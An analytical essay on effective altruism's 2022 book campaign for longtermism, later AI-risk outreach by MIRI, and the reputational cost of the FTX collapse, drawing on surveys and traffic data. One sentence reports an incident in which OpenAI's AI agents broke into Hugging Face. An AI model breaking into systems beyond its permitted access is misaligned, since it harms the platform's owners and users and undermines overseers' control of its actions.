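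The campaign did not make longtermism widely known. National surveys are a fair test of that, but they are poor at detecting almost any smaller effect. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If each of the 100,000 copies had gone to a different American adult who had never heard of the movement, national awareness would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points, or two people in a sample the size of the 2025 survey's.

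The campaign's intended audience was also far from typical. MacAskill hoped to reach philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers, and awareness varies with education. In April 2022, 11.7% of Americans with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7% of those who had finished only high school. *Pulse 2024*, the report on the 2024 survey, mentions separate research suggesting that awareness at elite American universities could average over 10%. The book could have become a common topic among students at a few such universities without changing the national figure. Finding out would have required asking those students the same questions shortly before and after the launch.

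### Recruitment

The expected-value argument for the campaign depended on some of the people who noticed the book changing careers, giving money or joining a group, and then continuing. The natural way to count them is to ask members how they first heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities reported that, before the launch, only 7.7% had first heard of it from one of the movement's own groups. Personal contacts, books, articles and blogs were more common sources. A book was therefore worth trying, but these answers predate MacAskill's book, so they cannot show how many people it brought in.

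The movement's organisations publish figures that don't isolate the months around the book's launch. Giving What We Can received a record 1,413 new pledges in the financial year that ended in June 2022, before the book came out. 80,000 Hours reported its 2022 results for the year as a whole, so they don't show what happened between August and October. It had also been spending more on its own marketing, so the book would not have been the only possible cause of a rise that autumn.

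Other measures were already growing fast before the launch. In October 2022 the movement's forum had 143% more active logged-in users than a year earlier, but the hours people spent on the forum had already risen by 124% in the year to June 2022. Attendance at the main conferences, called EA Global, nearly doubled in the following year to 5,484, according to Effective Ventures, but it had grown by 170% the year before. Attendance also partly reflects how many people the organisers chose to admit. The book may still have recruited people, but a movement growing this fast would have gained members in the autumn of 2022 anyway, and the published figures do not separate those members from people who joined because of the book.

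The likely number of recruits is also small compared with the uncertainty about the movement's size. In *Contra Stone On EA*, Alexander cited an estimate of 7,400 active effective altruists in 2020, with a range from 4,700 to 10,000, and growth of 14% a year. On that trend, the movement was gaining a little over 1,000 people a year by 2022. If every 1,000 copies sold brought in one lasting recruit, as in the earlier invented example, sales of 100,000 would add 100 people, too few to detect in an estimate with a range of more than 5,000.

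The campaign's recorded marketing spending was about $2 million. Cotton-Barratt guessed that a new member was worth $300,000, so seven lasting members who would not otherwise have joined would have justified the spending. If his guess was ten times too high, the number is about 70. But he valued a changed opinion at half as much as a new member, so giving 14 people a noticeably worse opinion of the movement would cancel the gain from seven recruits. Both thresholds are so low that neither flat national surveys nor high website traffic in October can show whether the money was well spent.

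### Two later campaigns on AI risk

Some members had told MacAskill in 2022 that the movement should simply warn people that catastrophe may be near. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with the risk of extinction from AI. They aimed to persuade readers of the title's claim, which doesn't depend on any view about what we owe distant generations. Readers who accept it have a reason to act without joining effective altruism or any other movement.

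The launch of Yudkowsky and Soares' book relied on pre-orders, as MacAskill's had. One supporter reported about 5,000 before publication and estimated that another 20,000 would take the book to the top of the *New York Times* list. Users betting play money on the Manifold prediction market *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78% chance that it would sell between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in its first year, and an 18% chance that it would sell between 100,000 and 499,999. The average forecast was higher, at 201,991 copies, because it included small chances of selling millions. The bettors thought the book would most likely sell fewer copies than Alexander credits to MacAskill's, though his figure covers more than one year. Their forecast doesn't measure actual sales, the cost of the launch or whether readers changed their minds.

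In July 2026 MIRI helped to pay for a month-long camp in Berkeley, California, for nearly 60 makers of online videos, many of them beginners. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, which shares the camp's name, reports that participants lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a short video every day. The organisers, the writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, sent home anyone who missed the midnight deadline. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel, and the organisers made a point of telling participants that they need not mention AI.

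The organisers wanted people who were more engaging than the usual researchers to explain AI risk, and they wanted participants to build audiences who trusted them. They also hoped to get to know some celebrities they could call on later. Vaughan would presumably have put 15-second videos near the bottom of his list of channels. The organisers accepted the loss of control because they thought the people who understood the subject best were bad at talking to everyone else. One mentor, the video essayist CJ the X, had said "everyone hates you guys" to attendees at a MIRI retreat.

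CJ, a participant, called the camp a "multi-million-dollar thing", but that is not a budget figure. keltan, an organiser who works at MIRI, hoped the camp would get more views per dollar than paid advertising. When Transformer reported on the camp, the organisers had not finished a full review. Most participants had no viral hit. Avalon Warren was probably the clearest success in line with the original aim. She has more than 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, but she made a video about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

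The most viewed video on the camp's feed was a joke about two best friends and had nothing to do with AI. Another participant, Avisha NessAiver, passed six million views with a video correcting misinformation about how much water data centres use. No measure of the 2022 campaign comes close to that number, though watching a short video takes far less commitment than buying a book. NessAiver was already an experienced science communicator, skilled enough to be mistaken for a mentor, and might have made a popular video without the camp. The video was also about water, so its views are weak evidence of whether the camp made anyone more worried about extinction.

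## What the FTX collapse cost the movement

### MacAskill's ties to Bankman-Fried

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and kept deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had earlier started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and FTX secretly let Alameda use customers' money. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) puts the debt to customers at about $8 billion. A New York court convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and money laundering.

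MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill encouraged him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then cryptocurrency. He sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American charity until 2019.

The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker, opened in February 2022 with a plan to spend up to $1 billion in its first year, and MacAskill became an unpaid adviser. By June the fund said it had spent $132 million. McBain counts $36.5 million of that for organisations in the Effective Ventures group. MacAskill had co-founded at least four of these organisations, and he chaired the group's British trustees. Much of the $36.5 million had probably not yet been paid, or went to the American charity, since the British accounts show only about £1.5 million from the FTX Foundation by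 the end of June.

Messages released in court also showed that MacAskill put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, to discuss investing billions of dollars in the purchase. Some effective altruists later asked why anyone would count that as charity. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, answered that Bankman-Fried expected to profit from the investment and so have more to give away. MacAskill had been cultivating Musk because Musk had pledged at least half his fortune to charity, which would have come to more than $100 billion.

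### What MacAskill said afterwards

MacAskill resigned from the Future Fund the day before the bankruptcy. He then wrote on Twitter that he wasn't certain what had happened, but that if FTX had misused deposits, he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and hated himself for falling for the deception. He said effective altruists should reject the idea that the ends justify the means, and posted passages from *What We Owe the Future* to show that he had rejected it before the scandal. Several people who replied on the movement's forum wanted to hear about his own role instead.

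*Personal reflections on FTX* explains why William MacAskill took so long to speak about the collapse in detail. His lawyers told him to stay quiet, and the date when they thought he could safely speak kept moving. He had a post ready by March 2023, but Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz feared that his account might influence other witnesses. Mintz finished its investigation in December 2023, and he recorded two long podcast interviews about FTX in March 2024.

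The hardest question for MacAskill concerned a dispute at Alameda in early 2018, when a group of staff tried to buy Bankman-Fried out and then left. Some of them told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed badly and always wanted to double down. MacAskill believed them and expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX prospered instead, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He noted that several former critics had come to the same view, and that some were trading on FTX or taking grants from the Future Fund.

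One commenter replied that this proved little, because staying friendly with FTX kept people close to its money. Another pointed out that *Time* had reported complaints to MacAskill about Bankman-Fried's ethics, while MacAskill recalled only complaints about Bankman-Fried's competence. One of the managers who had left wrote that the split had not felt benign at the time. The press had claimed that Bankman-Fried hid missing money from investors, but the manager wrote that this had not been the managers' central concern. The record supports the charge that MacAskill showed poor judgement better than the charge that he knew about the fraud. He more or less accepts that his judgement was poor. He wrote that he had been too quick to assume that anyone on the movement's side was honest. He also wrote that FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer, and that knowing this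 would have been more useful than knowing anybody's opinion of its founder.

### Two readings of the damage

In June 2023 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed the available surveys in *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* and concluded that the crash had changed feelings about the movement little. Their best evidence came from American campuses. Between November 2022 and February 2023, a survey commissioned by Rethink Priorities asked 233 students who had heard of effective altruism what it was and where they had heard of it, and only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Organisers of university groups rated their worry about their reputation on campus at 3.8 out of 10, and the two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect.

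The questions put to the students would have missed a lot. A student who had stopped liking the movement because of FTX might still have defined it as using evidence to do good, and said that a friend had mentioned it. One commenter suggested asking people whether they had any concerns about effective altruism. Most of the general public hadn't heard of the movement, but the few people who knew of both it and FTX liked the movement much less than those who knew only of the movement. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, though this estimate was highly uncertain.

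The same summary reported worse results among the movement's members, whom Rethink Priorities had surveyed in December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy. Their satisfaction with the movement had fallen by between half a point and a point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5, and over 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. The summary omitted the survey's finding that 38% were less likely to associate with effective altruism because of the crisis.

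Satisfaction with the movement fell by less than a point, and people argued about whether that was a large drop. Among the 951 members who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied, 53% were unchanged and 4% were more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who were less satisfied lowered their rating by one point. This looks like widespread mild disappointment, though the true fall was probably larger, because very dissatisfied people tend to leave a movement and stop answering its surveys.

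The anonymous analyst who tracked the movement's website traffic reached a much gloomier conclusion in October 2023, using records of what people had done:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | gained 289 a month | lost 153 a month |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 level | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donors to EA Funds, the movement's pooled funds | up on the previous year in every month since 2017 | down 10% on the previous year in early 2023, and 20% by September |
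| Clearly negative searches among the 19 that Google most associated with the movement | 1 | 8 |

The newsletter figures imply a shortfall of about 4,000 subscribers over the following nine months, compared with the old trend. The fall in pledges is harder to interpret because Giving What We Can had just had a record year and may not have run its usual new-year pledge drive in January 2023. Even excluding January, pledges fell by about 70%.

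The two assessments are compatible because they concern different people. Most students and members of the public had never heard of effective altruism, so the scandal could not put them off it. Someone about to promise 10% of their income to charity has usually read about the movement first, and by 2023 that reading would have included FTX. A reassuring average for the whole public is therefore weak evidence about the few thousand people who might have joined next, and even weaker evidence about officials and journalists. The Centre's staff had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed, but had no survey data on them.

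### Why the figures fell

The timing makes FTX's collapse the obvious cause of the decline, but disillusionment may account for only part of it. FTX had been one of the movement's largest donors, and its funding ended abruptly. The Centre and other organisations also cut back their outreach after the collapse, and a newsletter that nobody promotes will shrink as readers unsubscribe, whatever they think of Bankman-Fried.

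80,000 Hours belonged to the same charity group and shared most of the same reputation, but its figures held up much better. Visits to its website, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for careers advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but the analyst agreed that its numbers did not show a large effect. A member of its outreach staff said it had probably the biggest outreach team in the movement, with three full-time staff, and the analyst wondered whether its advertising had helped. If so, some of the decline elsewhere came from organisations publicising themselves less. Alternatively, people seeking careers advice may have cared less about the movement's leaders than people pledging money did.

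The 80,000 Hours employee also thought that many of the declines were a return to normal after an exceptional boom. That is plausible for the forum, where activity had more than doubled in a year and then fell back to roughly its early 2022 level. It does not fit the donor figures well. In the five previous years, EA Funds had on average 36% more donors in December than in November, because many people give at the end of the year. In December 2022 the increase was 6%. Outreach cuts had only just begun, and most of the slump in cryptocurrency prices had happened before November, so these can hardly explain why so many of the usual December donors did not give. Some loss of trust probably contributed.

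People raising money for the Effective Ventures organisations told the Centre that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about movement building, a few had deliberately given more to fill the gap, and most had carried on as before. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that, apart from the lost FTX money, the collapse did moderate damage to large-scale funding.

By 2026 the movement was growing again. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), donations through effective giving had risen by 40 to 50% in a year to about $1.8 billion, Giving What We Can had passed 10,000 pledges, and the community was growing by about 20% a year. The rise in donations doesn't necessarily mean the public had forgiven the movement, because a few very rich donors can account for much of the total. The pledge figure is cumulative, so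 it doesn't show whether people were signing up as fast as they had in early 2022. Still, predictions in 2023 that the damage would steadily worsen were wrong.

### What the book campaign added

The fraud would have been front-page news even if MacAskill had never written a book. Bankman-Fried was famous, he owed customers billions, and he had told interviewers for years that he was making money to give it away. Any reporter who asked where he got that idea would have found MacAskill.

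The campaign made the connection with Bankman-Fried more vivid. McBain reports that MacAskill celebrated publication at a dinner Bankman-Fried hosted at a Manhattan restaurant with a $438 tasting menu. The campaign also made MacAskill much better known just before he became an awkward choice of spokesman. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), he wrote that he had not realised before the launch how many people saw him as the movement's spokesperson, and that the scale of the coverage had made the problem worse.

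The cost of that became clear once the scandal broke. MacAskill was simultaneously the movement's best-known advocate, a trustee of its main charity group and a former adviser to the disgraced donor's fund. He later said that the second and third roles had badly limited his ability to perform the first. A campaign that had spread attention among several authors would have left someone free to speak. (It might also have sold fewer books.)

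Some people saw a risk to the movement's image before the collapse. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* quoted a message, first published by *The New Yorker*, from a Slack channel for the movement's leaders. The message's author warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and closely tied to effective altruism in others, and called this a major vulnerability. Another commenter had advised against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund, and in November 2021 had privately estimated a 10% chance each year that FTX's customers would lose money, through hacking or bad investments rather than fraud. It isn't clear that either warning reached the people running the book campaign.

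Traffic to the movement's main website gives a rough comparison of the attention drawn by the book launch and by the FTX collapse. The launch had already raised homepage views well above normal in October 2022, and they almost doubled in November, although FTX went bankrupt only on the 11th. The scandal therefore probably brought more additional views in under three weeks than the book had in all of October. Many of the visitors it brought would have come without the book, and some may have read their first account of effective altruism on the homepage.

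The launch probably made the damage somewhat worse, mainly by tying the movement's reputation closely to MacAskill's. There is little sign that it turned the wider public against longtermism, since few people connected FTX with the movement. It could have done the most harm among the philanthropists, policymakers and ambitious graduates the campaign had hoped to win over, because they were the most likely to have followed both stories.

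### Critics and the book

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, described the launch as longtermism's "coming out party" and the bankruptcy as the moment the public mood changed. But in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she calls the fraud a "sideshow" because she thinks the movement would be just as corrupt if all its donors had obeyed the law. In her view, longtermists attract billionaires because they never question the economic system that made them rich, and they treat the suffering of people alive today as minor compared with the possible loss of trillions of future lives.

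Crary cites as evidence MacAskill's best guess in the book that some people would survive even 15 degrees of global warming. She finds it chilling that he dwells on whether humanity would die out when far less warming is already killing people. He also says that solving climate change means companies like Shell going out of business. She dismisses this as empty talk because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities. A longtermist could fairly answer that asking whether a disaster would end humanity does not imply that lesser disasters are unimportant. Her complaint about Shell is stronger, though donating to a group that campaigns against fossil fuels could serve the aim she accuses him of abandoning.

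Crary also argues that longtermists have few safeguards against reasoning that would justify almost any means to prevent extinction. FTX became a concrete example of this worry. People who spend money on themselves get less out of each extra million, so they have reason to avoid huge gambles. Bankman-Fried told interviewers that this did not apply to people who give their money away, and that they should therefore take bigger risks. MacAskill replies that fraud violates the ordinary moral rules that effective altruists ought to respect, and in November 2022 he posted passages from the book in which he had said so. He has since conceded that he used to treat this point as an afterthought when explaining effective altruism and should have built it in from the start.

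Adam Becker made a simpler argument in his book *More Everything Forever*. In a passage that Carrigan, in *Why didn’t Will MacAskill predict Sam Bankman-Fried’s malfeasance?*, quotes with delight, Becker says that MacAskill had far more information than most people about Bankman-Fried and still failed to foresee what would happen within months of publishing a book about the far future. Carrigan adds that a man who ignored repeated warnings about a friend has no business asking people to trust his moral judgement about the distant future. (He also says that Bankman-Fried gave MacAskill's organisations tens of billions of dollars, which is wildly too high.)

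MacAskill was not alone in missing the fraud. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds within the year at 1.3%, and most professional investors who could have made a fortune by betting against it didn't. Longtermists also argue that some present actions, such as preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone, would improve the future under a wide range of conditions, and they don't claim to predict individual events centuries ahead. Becker's joke is therefore a weak criticism of the philosophy. It is a stronger criticism of MacAskill's judgment about whom the movement should trust, because he had heard complaints that the forecasters on Metaculus mostly had not.

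### A quieter approach, and second thoughts

The Centre for Effective Altruism hired a head of communications in September 2022, just after the launch, because nobody was clearly responsible for the movement's public image. By June 2023 its communications team had decided against another press campaign like the one for the book. The team feared that journalists would write mainly about FTX, and that coverage would make the movement better known just before Bankman-Fried's trial brought more bad news. People in the movement were also still arguing about what effective altruism should be, which made it a poor time to advertise.

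The team planned instead to improve the movement's own channels and present effective altruism as something like a university, a place for research and intellectual exploration. It spent much of its effort that summer on publicity about AI safety, which it deliberately kept separate from the movement's name. The team's head guessed that the name was at best neutral for that work and might do harm.

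MacAskill meanwhile tried to make himself less prominent. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, he said he would leave the British board, stop giving the opening and closing talks at the movement's main conferences for a while, and help other people become public advocates. He admitted this would be difficult, because fame, like book sales, tends to go to a very few people, and journalists who interview him have a reason to exaggerate his importance. He thought outsiders saw effective altruism as a single organisation when nobody was really in charge of it, so it was blamed as a central authority would be but couldn't act like one. By 2024 he had partly changed his mind and leaned towards letting the Centre manage the movement.

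Two years after the communications plan, MacAskill thought the caution had lasted too long. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he complained of a "PR mentality" in which leaders asked what was good for the brand before asking what was true. He didn't claim to know what they should have done right after the collapse, but he thought the habit had since done little except make online discussion duller and spread the belief that the movement was finished. He argued that effective altruists will be controversial anyway, because they say unpopular things and now have enemies on the left, on the right and in the technology industry. Further controversy would therefore do them less harm, he thought, and they should argue openly for whatever they think is important, as Peter Singer does.

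The conclusion doesn't quite follow. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a movement that will always be controversial has more reason to care about people's opinions, because it can still make more enemies and those opinions determine how large it can become. MacAskill's better argument, in the same essay, is that a group that trims its views to protect its image will end up working on the wrong problems, which is a reason to be honest even when honesty damages that image. He also acknowledged that recent efforts to bring in more people and money had gone fairly well, so his complaint was mostly about the quality of the movement's ideas. In March 2026 he was again discussing the movement's recovery with a general audience, on a podcast with Harris (2026), in *EA, AI, and the End of Work*.

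### Bankman-Fried's name in AI politics

Three years after the bankruptcy, the association with FTX was still useful to the movement's opponents. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

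By Weiss-Blatt's own account, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. Bankman-Fried had been unable to fund anything since 2022. Naming him does little to explain where the money comes from, but it associates the case for regulating AI with a convicted fraudster. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports technological progress and pays for nonpartisan work on the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers those donors talk about. If the donors had bought American public opinion, one would expect more people to share their fears. Adelstein also said that a serious risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.
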